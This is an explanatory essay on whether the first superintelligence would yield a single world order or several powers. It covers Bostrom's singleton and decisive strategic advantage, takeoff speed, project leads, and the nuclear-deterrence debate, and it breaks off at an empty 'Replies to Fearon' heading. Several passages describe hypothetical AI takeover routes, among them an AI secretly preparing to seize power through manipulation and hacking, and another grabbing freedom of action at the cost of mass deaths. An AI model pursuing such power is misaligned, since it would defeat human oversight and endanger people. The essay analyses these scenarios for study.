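# Singleton or Multipolar World after the First Superintelligence, and the Lesson of the American Nuclear Monopoly

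## What are a singleton, a multipolar outcome and a decisive strategic advantage?

An AI far more capable than any human, and the people behind it, may gain great power over everyone else. Some writers think the first such AI, or the company or state that owns it, could end up ruling the world. Others expect several powers to build one at about the same time, or to catch up soon enough that nobody can rule the rest. The best-known historical comparison is 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs.

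The dispute has reached governments. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended a programme to acquire human-level AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race to build such AI would be dangerous for everybody. But it agrees with the race's advocates that a state with a decisive advantage in AI could move the world "from anarchy to hierarchy". In international relations, anarchy means only that no authority stands above the states. The paper adds that if people lost control of the AI, the AI itself might be at the top of the hierarchy.

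### Superintelligence, takeoff and projects

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically all cognitive work. It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall and colleagues describe as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. They suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs.

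The takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is fast if it takes days or weeks, and slow if it takes years or decades. "Fast" and "slow" describe only how long the takeoff lasts, not when it begins, so a person can consistently think that human-level AI is a long way off and that the takeoff will last only a month.

One reason to expect a short takeoff is a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good, which Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, and the machines it designed would be better still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, a takeoff in which AI improves AI, so each advance speeds up the next. Recursive self-improvement is a broader term, which Ord also uses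 when humans still do almost all the research or when the gains fizzle out. AI already helps write the code for new AI systems, so the loop exists in this weak sense, but that doesn't show it can become explosive. If the loop did become explosive, a rival only a few months behind could face a far more capable system, which is why Ord thinks recursive self-improvement makes a winner-take-all contest more likely.

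The contestants in such a race are projects. A project is the company, state or coalition that builds and runs an AI system. The people who build the system need not be the people in charge, as was the case with the physicists of the Manhattan Project. Katja Grace (2014) adds in *Superintelligence 7*, a set of notes for a reading group, that those who make decisions for the project may also differ from those who make decisions for the finished AI. A company might sell versions of its system to many organisations, each with its own aims. Together, the copies could then outproduce humanity without any one person or group directing them all. Grace regards this spread of control as normal for a new technology.

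That would be one kind of multipolar outcome, a world after superintelligence in which two or more independent powers remain and none can overrule the rest. Arnold and Dakara's *Multipolar Scenarios* uses a simpler definition, a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. The powers could be states, companies or AI systems, and they need not be equal. The term also doesn't imply that the arrangement will last. *Paths to singleton*, an essay that maps the possible results of a takeoff, describes a world under one superintelligent agent as very likely to be stable, but says a world of several may or may not persist.

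### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency would have at least the power to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and the power to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The United Nations has neither power, since it cannot tax anyone or overrule its strongest members.

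Some of Bostrom's examples of a singleton are familiar from political thought, such as a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. A friendly superintelligent machine would also be a singleton if no other entity were strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. So would a human mind that someone had copied into a computer and enhanced until it could dominate the world.

Two further examples have no ruler. In the first, all sufficiently advanced people or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values. Bostrom would count those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an agency in his broad sense. In the second, a moral code tells its followers to favor one another. While the followers are few, an outsider loses little by ignoring them. Once there are enough of them, and they can detect and punish breaches, an outsider does better by joining, and the code can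 spread until it covers everybody. If it is also prescriptive enough to coordinate what world society does, it amounts to a singleton.

These last cases stretch the definition, because common values alone do not obviously give anyone the power to stop a future dissenter, unless those values include a readiness to act against one. Bostrom defines the term this broadly because all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, which a world of independent powers may be unable to solve. He thinks a civilisation with this ability may develop very differently, over the long run, from one without it. Whether it develops for the better depends on the singleton, which Bostrom says could be good, bad or neutral.

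A singleton could contain at least as much variety as a liberal democracy, which has one government and millions of citizens with conflicting aims. Its inhabitants, or representatives they elect, could decide its goals. A machine singleton might only enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. Bostrom warns against picturing every singleton as a large human bureaucracy, which people associate with rigidity and micromanagement.

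By definition, a singleton has no independent power within its reach. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation lay within reach. The colonists, for example, would be a second power at the highest level, free to arm themselves or refuse an order. A power that ruled the Earth but let settlers leave on their own terms could therefore stop being a singleton even if it kept full control of the Earth. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another.

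### Decisive strategic advantage

The third main term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Grace's summary defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Advocates of an AI race seldom use the phrase. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz's *counter considerations on ai arms races*, an analysis from the research group Convergence Analysis, treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's term.

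Complete world domination is a very demanding standard. Mateusz points out that the United States was stronger by every measure than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, yet could not impose the political result it wanted. His more extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. This is weaker evidence because, as he concedes, no industrial country has had much to gain from subduing the island. But the example illustrates a usually unstated condition, which is that racing advocates want to prevail by morally acceptable means. A power that could win only by mass killing would not have the advantage they have in mind.

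Wrecking the world also takes less power than ruling it. Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) therefore uses the term "major strategic advantage" for a level of advantage sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI might act with only that much advantage. It might be trying to win some freedom of action before other, more powerful AIs could stop it, rather than to take over, and hundreds of millions of people could die in the attempt.

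Whether a technology gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage depends on the circumstances and on what rivals have. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point about AI in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). A very advanced system might give its owner a decisive advantage over competitors who had only the AI of 2025, but not over competitors whose systems were only slightly behind.

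Writers differ over whether the advantage must last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a definition in which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and sustain that position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) likewise describes believers in the idea as thinking that a leader could make its advantage permanent. Bostrom's wording does not require the advantage to last. A power might have the means to dominate the world for eighteen months, then lose them because it did nothing while others caught up. This is roughly what people say about the United States after 1945, and a definition that requires permanence would rule it out.

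Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive strategic advantage will prove possible, because the holder would have to reduce the harm it could expect from retaliation to a bearable level. Mateusz distinguishes the claim that such an advantage is possible from others that often accompany it. The claim that the United States could build an AI that confers the advantage soon enough to justify the cost is stronger than the claim that such an AI is possible in principle. Neither claim implies the moral judgement that American supremacy would be good. Nor does it follow that racing is the best policy, because rivals will react. Mateusz finds that advocates usually argue over this last claim and take the rest for granted.

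### Having the advantage and using it

Bostrom asks separately whether a project will obtain a decisive strategic advantage and whether it would use that advantage to form a singleton. The holder might hesitate because it had moral objections, feared the consequences or could not get its members to agree. Patell and Guest base a strategy on this distinction. By "restraint" they mean a decision by the United States not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if it had AI that would let it do so easily. They say restraint is hard to believe in because governments change their personnel, people change their aims, and overwhelming power may itself alter what its holder wants.

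Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* closes part of the gap by defining the advantage as an actor having both the unilateral ability and the "plausible political will" to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own, while its own development continues.

This departs from Bostrom in two ways. Pimpale does not require conquest, on the ground that an actor who can permanently freeze its rivals' progress and keep advancing will come to dominate the world anyway. And Pimpale brings in willingness, because a weapon that its owner would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly count as decisive. It follows that the same weapon can be decisive in one pair of hands and useless in another. Pimpale's example is a germ that would kill 99 per cent of humanity and spare a chosen few, which a terrorist group might accept and a democracy would not. It also follows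 that the advantage need not involve war. An enforceable treaty that put advanced AI under a single international laboratory, with strong punishments for defectors, would give it to the countries that jointly led the project. (The word "unilateral" sits a little awkwardly here, and the example works only if the coalition counts as one actor.)

Pimpale's definition is more practical for judging particular weapons, because analysts don't have to consider plans that nobody would carry out. It is less useful for the larger question, because it settles by definition part of what we want to find out. If a state could have subdued the world but chose not to, it had a decisive strategic advantage under Bostrom's definition but may never have had one under Pimpale's, in which case we would overlook its restraint.

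An actor can also use a decisive strategic advantage without attacking. Pimpale notes that some capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, work even when others know about them, so the threat of using them can make others back down. Other capabilities, such as a hidden swarm of drones, work only while they are secret, so their owner can benefit from them only by striking. An actor with the first kind could form a singleton through threats alone.

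### The singleton hypothesis

In his 2005 paper, Bostrom also proposes the singleton hypothesis, which is that intelligent life that originated on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He considers the question open but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not.

His main historical reason is a long trend towards larger units of social organisation. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, then to city-states and nation states, and more recently to multinational organisations and regional alliances that sit above the states. If the trend continues, it ends in a single order. Bostrom also lists technologies that might help bring this about, including better surveillance (such as reliable lie detection), mind control, communications and AI. Cryptography might hinder it, because as more of life and the economy moves online, strong encryption could make it harder for an authority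 to see what people are doing. But Bostrom expects this to hinder only singletons that depend on strong central control. A singleton based on a widely shared moral code might not need such control.

The trend is suggestive at best. Bands, cities and nations all had neighbours, and fear of neighbours is one reason groups unite. A world order would have to form without that pressure, so the last step differs in kind from the earlier ones. The hypothesis also sets no date, and a tyranny, a federation or a moral consensus would each satisfy it, so one can accept it and still think the first superintelligence is unlikely to take over the world.

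A singleton can form without a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom suggests that support for one could build gradually if problems that only a singleton can solve became more pressing and visible. A catastrophe might speed this up, as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations, the most ambitious attempts so far at even a limited world government. Resistance could also prevent a singleton if people thought the drawbacks and risks outweighed the benefits.

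### From a lead to a lasting order

The route to a singleton through superintelligence has four steps. First, one project must gain a lead, meaning that its nearest follower would need some time to reach the leader's current capability. Second, the lead must amount to a decisive strategic advantage. This is far from guaranteed, because more capable software does not by itself disarm rivals, and they may act before the gap opens. Third, the project must choose to use its advantage. Finally, the order it sets up must survive revolt from within and competition from outside.

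Any of these four links can fail while the others hold. If each has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held, the whole chain has about a 41 per cent chance. That figure covers only this route to a singleton, since one could also arise later or by agreement.

Once an order is secure, what it does with its position matters more than how it came about. If it could keep rivals from ever emerging, its choices might have effects for a very long time and well beyond the Earth.

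## How far ahead would the first superintelligence be?

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the lead that one project usually has over the next in a technology race. If the takeoff is shorter than the lead, the first project will finish before its nearest rival has started. If the takeoff is much longer, several projects will go through it at the same time.

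Bostrom looks at races of the twentieth century to judge how large a lead usually is. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did so 49 months later. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States followed in about four months. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth ten months before John Glenn. Grace summarizes the gaps on the whole list as a few months to a few years. The competitors were governments that could spend almost without limit, so these races are only a loose guide to a contest between companies.

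A fast takeoff, lasting days or weeks, would therefore almost certainly produce one superintelligence before any rival began its own takeoff. In a slow takeoff, followers would have time to copy, hire and catch up, and Bostrom expects that no project would ever be overwhelmingly ahead. A moderate takeoff would last months or a few years, about as long as the gaps between projects, so it could produce either one clear leader or several close competitors.

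Even when two projects' takeoffs overlap, the leader can finish with far more capable AI. In one of Bostrom's examples, the takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead. The leader takes nine months to reach what he calls the crossover, the point after which the system does more to improve itself than everyone else does, and only three more to reach superintelligence. When the leader finishes, the follower is six months into its own takeoff and still three months short of the crossover. The gap is large because most of the gain comes late in the takeoff, whereas with even progress the follower would already be halfway to superintelligence.

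### What widens or closes the gap

Diffusion closes the gap as rivals read the leader's papers, hire its staff, buy its products or steal its files. A government can also close it by regulating the leader or seizing its gains. But a leader may find it easier to stay ahead once it is far ahead. RAND, an American research institute, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a self-reinforcing lead that grows until rivals can no longer catch up. Bostrom adds that AI may reduce problems of loyalty, since a project that relied mostly on loyal AI systems would have fewer human employees who could leave, gossip or spy.

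Companies already use secrecy to protect their leads. Between August and October 2026, staff of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

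Spies may get such information anyway, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Bostrom was less sure, because he thought a project watching the leader closely might still need months to change its approach. In the discussion under Grace's notes, a reader called Larks objected that anyone with the leader's code could simply run it. Another reader answered that a rival may take a while to accept that its own technology is losing, and that the code may suit only the leader's computers. Besides, a thief gets only the current system, so if the leader's systems are improving quickly, the thief must keep stealing or have enough computing power to continue alone.

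### What a lead of seven months could mean

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that the time horizon of AI systems doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the system completes half the time.

If both projects improve at this pace, a leader that is 7.2 months ahead is two doublings ahead, so its time horizon is 4 times as long. In general, the ratio of the two time horizons is 2 raised to the power L/D, where L is the lead and D is the doubling time. If self-improvement cut the doubling time to 0.6 months, the same lead would be twelve doublings, and the ratio would be 4,096.

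How much a horizon 4,096 times as long helps depends on the length of the task, so the ratio does not measure relative power, or even relative intelligence. Suppose the follower's system has a horizon of 24 hours and makes fatal mistakes at a steady rate. It would complete about 79 per cent of eight-hour tasks. A horizon 4 times as long would raise this to 94 per cent, and one 4,096 times as long to over 99.99 per cent, so the larger ratio hardly matters for tasks of this length. It matters a great deal for a thousand-hour project, which the follower would practically never finish and the system with the longest horizon would finish more than 99 per cent of the time.

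Ord compares a time horizon to an engineer's "mean time between failures". It could in principle become infinite, but that would mean only that the system did the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

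The doubling time looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It is less clear how far the trend extends beyond software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where AI can get plenty of practice because a computer can check its answers. Power over other people also takes money, factories, weapons and allies, which no test of this kind measures.

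### One project racing ahead, or many moving together

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could destroy humanity, debated this question with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought that one project's AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do vastly more, so he thought an AI project might also find a modest design change with huge effects. Hanson expected many projects to advance together, each borrowing most of what it used from others.

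According to Grace, Hanson thinks the disagreement depends mainly on whether innovations in architecture, the overall design of a system, can make that much difference. In nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one that did, and he concluded that "overall architecture matters a lot less than getting lots of detail right". But that experience ended in the 1990s, and the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, has since had a very large effect. Google's researchers published it in 2017, and Google's rivals gained at least as much from it as Google did. The transformer therefore supports Yudkowsky's view that one design can matter a great deal, but also Hanson's view that the benefits spread beyond the innovator.

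Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a more economic version of Hanson's view in a guest contribution to Grace's notes. New technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. A small group with better technology still does less research than everyone else combined, and it usually sells the technology, which is more useful when more people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

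That figure depends on the size of the team, and projects have grown. Chatham House, a British research institute, puts large American technology companies' 2025 spending on data centres, computing and other infrastructure at over $300 billion. By Christiano's reasoning, a project with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold jump, which is still large but much easier to imagine.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumes for the sake of argument that progress will be continuous, and argues that a leader could still pull far ahead of its rivals. Christiano has compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. At that speed, thirty years of industrial progress would take between four months and three years, so a lead of ordinary length could be worth as much as a lead of decades used to be. The leader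 can also use whatever its rivals publish while keeping its own discoveries secret.

Kokotajlo later reviewed the essay and wrote that one of its key arguments was flawed because leads tend to shrink in calendar time as progress speeds up. He still tentatively thought a decisive strategic advantage was more likely this time than in past technological revolutions.

Whether the lead shrinks depends on whether the leader's AI also speeds up its rivals' research. The leader in the earlier example is 7.2 months, or two doublings, ahead. If it sells its best AI to everybody, and the doubling time falls to 0.6 months for all projects simultaneously, the follower is still two doublings behind but can now cover them in 1.2 months. The ratio stays at 4. If each project has only its own AI to help it, the follower speeds up only when it reaches the level at which the leader sped up. It then stays 7.2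 months behind, and the ratio climbs to 4,096. So a company's decision to sell its best system or use it only internally may matter as much as the speed of the takeoff.

Christiano expects companies to sell their AI rather than hoard it. Grace thinks they will hardly need to deliberate, because one option will be obviously better in the circumstances. She gives the example of a lone inventor of writing, who might have hoped to take over the world with it but would have been wrong to hoard it. However, an AI that does research, unlike writing, is useful to its owner even if nobody else has it.

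### How steep the takeoff could get

A leader gains most if each improvement takes less time than the one before. Ord describes a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. In the model, AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The speed becomes infinite after four years. A rival that started a year later would have completed two doublings by then.

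Nobody expects a real machine to become infinitely fast, and Ord's paper is about where models that predict this break down. He gives most weight to the generation time, which is how long one round of AI improving AI takes. He proves that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. The amount each round adds makes surprisingly little difference.

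Some rounds of improvement take seconds, such as rewriting the software that surrounds a model. Developing better training methods takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades. Ord thinks each kind of round has some minimum duration, and that the very short ones soon run out of things to improve. His most plausible path is superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises, then exponential growth at a steady but much higher rate, and finally a plateau.

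If each round takes at least two months, a project six months ahead can be at most about three rounds ahead. But in Ord's mathematics each round can be worth far more than the last, so a three-round lead could still be a large one.

The lead also depends on where progress plateaus. If every project meets the same ceiling, the gap is widest while the leader is climbing and closes when the followers reach the ceiling too, so the leader's advantage is temporary unless it acts before then. Ord also considers ceilings set by a project's initial design or the data it could train on. Projects might then plateau at different levels, and a latecomer with a better design could overtake the leader.

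The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion at all. Rendall and colleagues say that his *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) may be among the strongest sceptical pieces. Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that computing runs into physical and financial limits. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. If he is right, the leader runs into these difficulties first and its followers catch up.

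The chess example is weaker than it looks because, as Ord points out, the usual chess rating, Elo, is a logarithm of playing strength. Progress that is linear in Elo points is exponential in the odds of beating a given opponent, and no one has shown which scale is the natural one. But Thorstad's other arguments don't depend on the choice of scale, and Ord accepts that bottlenecks are likely at some stage.

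Some direct evidence now comes from METR's study of Anthropic, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR thinks the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; "RSI" is recursive self-improvement) adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

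This counts against the view that diminishing returns have already set in. It covers about a year, though, and Anthropic withheld the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how far the acceleration might go.

### The leads of 2026

METR's estimate that the pace has doubled relies partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. For models from all developers, the figure is 1.4. Anthropic may be pulling away, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two other explanations: the index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

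Outsiders have trouble measuring any company's lead because the best systems are not on sale. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress has not changed. That argument fails once Anthropic's internal models are considered. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that AI companies run their systems with about 10,000 times the computing power of an ordinary user, which would give them an advantage even with the same model. A rival that judges the leader by its latest release may therefore greatly underestimate the gap. The leader can misjudge the rival in the same way if the rival has unreleased models too.

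The best open models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. A government with enough computers can start from the open models instead of from nothing, so a leader would have to get far beyond them before most of the world could no longer compete.

The clearest gap between countries is in computing power. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance (GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models) and China had about 15 per cent, according to Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*. American organisations produced 40 notable models in 2024, Chinese ones 15 and European ones 3. China has an advantage in people, since it trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, although many of the best go to work in the United States. None of these figures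 measures a lead in months, and the chip figures are a year and a half old.

Chatham House expects power over AI to spread. Military spending, distrust of foreign suppliers and a possible fall in the value of AI companies could help smaller countries build their own AI industries. It thinks China and smaller countries are better placed in the races to spread AI through the economy and find uses for it than in the race to build the most advanced AI. This is a plausible forecast about markets, but it is of little help in predicting who will reach superintelligence first, and Chatham House agrees that the United States and China are firmly ahead at the frontier. Segal addresses that question more directly, warning that the countries behind these two may never catch up if advanced AI can rapidly improve itself.

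### Company or government

Segal's 75 per cent is the share held by the United States as a whole, and no single American project controls it. If five companies split it equally, each would have 15 per cent, the same as all of China. So it matters a great deal whether the lead belongs to a company or to its government.

In the United States, companies currently have the money for AI and understand their systems better than regulators do. Segal compares the roughly $3.3 billion the US government put into non-military AI research in fiscal year 2025 with the more than $109 billion American private investors put into AI in 2024. In China, he writes, the Communist Party is clearly in command, even where the interests of firms and the state differ.

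Bostrom expected states to step in if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. They might miss it, particularly if a small project had hidden from the start or if companies and academics had persuaded officials that the research was harmless. Today's leading projects are large, and their data centres are hard to hide. Larks, in Grace's reading group, noted that a government can nationalise the most successful projects more easily than it can ban all of them.

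The US government has already shown it can intervene. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. However, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

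So a company that is ahead of every other company may still need the government's permission to sell what it has made. But ordering the company to withdraw a product does not give officials control of the model or the knowledge to build the next one. The order may even lengthen the company's lead, because rivals cannot buy or imitate a system that stays off the market.

The government has less control over what a company agrees to do. Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk while the armed forces were still using its Claude model in operations in Iran. Segal concludes that it is still unsettled whether firms or the state should govern AI. If the state took over, it could give the leading project the chips of all the others, and the lead over China would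 then be larger than any one company's.

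## Could a lead in AI become military control of the world?

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to turning a lead in AI into military control of the world. A state with a second-strike capability can retaliate after being attacked, so even an attacker with a much better army could lose some of its own cities. An article in Lawfare therefore argues that nuclear deterrence, not AI itself, is the most important element of the AI race. The winner of that race will not rule the world if AI leaves deterrence intact, and everyone, including the winner, will be in danger if AI undermines it.

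In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon (2025) explains why the obstacle is so large. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety from invasion depended on the size of its forces, its economy and its alliances. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so size matters much less. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 2 per cent of China's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has a far larger arsenal but has not been able to make the Kim government give up its weapons.

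Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and a government fighting for its survival cares a great deal. So a state could be far ahead in AI and still have to back down in a crisis with a weaker nuclear power.

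### What would have to fail

Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* says that deterrence requires the victim's leaders to be able and willing to order retaliation, enough of their weapons to survive the attack, and the retaliation to get through and do damage the attacker cares about. An advantage that leaves all of these conditions in place is not decisive, because the fear of retaliation would still restrain the state that holds it.

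An attacker would need to break only one of them, but would have to break it almost completely. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads and an attack has a 99 per cent chance of eliminating each one, independently of the others. On average, two warheads would survive, and the probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of eliminating them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent for each warhead.

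Real failures are not independent, since one breakthrough might expose a whole fleet of submarines and one wrong assumption by the attacker might save it. An attacker that could bear the loss of a city or two would also not need a perfect strike. But it would have to judge all this before striking. To rule the world, it would have to succeed against every nuclear state or frighten the remaining ones into giving in.

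*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the holder's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly amounts to military control of the world, but subnuclear dominance would still matter a great deal to most countries, because they have no nuclear weapons of their own.

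### The case that deterrence could fail

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom names six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. Grace's reading notes, *Superintelligence 8* (2014), list them as intelligence amplification (improving its own intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI with only some of these could use them to get the rest. For example, an AI very good at AI research could give itself social skills.

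Several of the cognitive "superpowers" Bostrom describes in a superintelligent AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. Technology research might produce better sensors and defences, hacking might disable communications, and social manipulation might weaken a leader's will to retaliate. In Bostrom's scenario, an AI seeks power for itself and prepares in secret, so its opponents get little warning. A government with an obedient AI could use the same abilities.

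But Bostrom calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that met this standard in strategy, hacking and weapons research would be very hard to resist, almost by definition. So the superpowers on his list would be sufficient for a takeover, but the first superintelligence might not have them. Surpassing the next-best project is much easier than surpassing everyone else combined, especially if the others have strong AI too.

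Leopold Aschenbrenner made the military claim most forcefully in a 2024 essay, which Pimpale credits with much of the idea's current influence on policy. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army, the world's fourth largest, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

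Aschenbrenner also thinks the advantage would defeat nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. The Gulf War gives this part of the argument little support, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and even so the coalition left Saddam Hussein in power. The war is good evidence that a technological lead can win battles with few losses, but the claim about deterrence rests only on his forecast of what AI will invent.

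Hendrycks and colleagues are more cautious. They say that AI might expose submarines by making the ocean "transparent", reveal mobile launchers, produce an effective missile defence, or lead to weapons nobody has thought of yet. It might also generate deceptions so elaborate that a victim no longer knew what was happening. They are concerned mainly because superintelligence would speed up all military innovation, so its owner would not have to rely on any one weapon. They compare the possible imbalance to that between the conquistadors and the Aztecs. However, they think rivals would try to sabotage such a project before it gave its owner that advantage.

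Some military forces take decades to replace, and faster research could make a weapon that is safe today obsolete before its owner can replace it. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, gives an example. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030, then by 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first deployed, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond what planners would have expected at the end of its service life. The example doesn't show that a tenfold speed-up will happen, or that even a century of progress would make submarines easy to find.

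### The case that deterrence would hold

Fearon thinks AI could undo the nuclear revolution only by enabling a disarming first strike or providing a nearly perfect defence. He considers both unlikely, and he means his argument to cover superintelligence as well as human-level AI. He complains that the debate often turns into Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. If people may assume that an AI has any ability physics allows, no defence against it is conceivable and they have nothing left to discuss.

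He therefore starts with what even a superintelligence would struggle to do. It can't predict the result of a coin toss without detailed information about the toss. If a general privately chooses at random between several plans, it has no evidence of his choice until the order goes out. Complex events are also hard to predict, because they depend on vast numbers of interactions that nobody observes. A disarming strike would be one of these events, since thousands of machines and people would have to perform as intended. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation against the real enemy. An AI could run better simulations, but its owner would have no good way to check them.

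The defender has many ways to make the problem harder, such as adding decoys, dispersing and hiding its forces, and isolating their control systems from outside networks. A successful cyberattack on those systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical attack or overthrow the government. Better missile defence also gives rivals a reason to stop relying on missiles. Fearon points out that Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

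Fearon expects AI to help in conventional war. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and the first country to exploit AI might gain similarly against a state without nuclear weapons, or take marginal territory from a state that has them. He also accepts that AI might improve the odds of a first strike against nuclear forces as they are now arranged. He thinks the target would respond by rearranging its forces, which would be expensive and could itself be dangerous. He worries less about a planned attack than about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

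### Replies to Fearon

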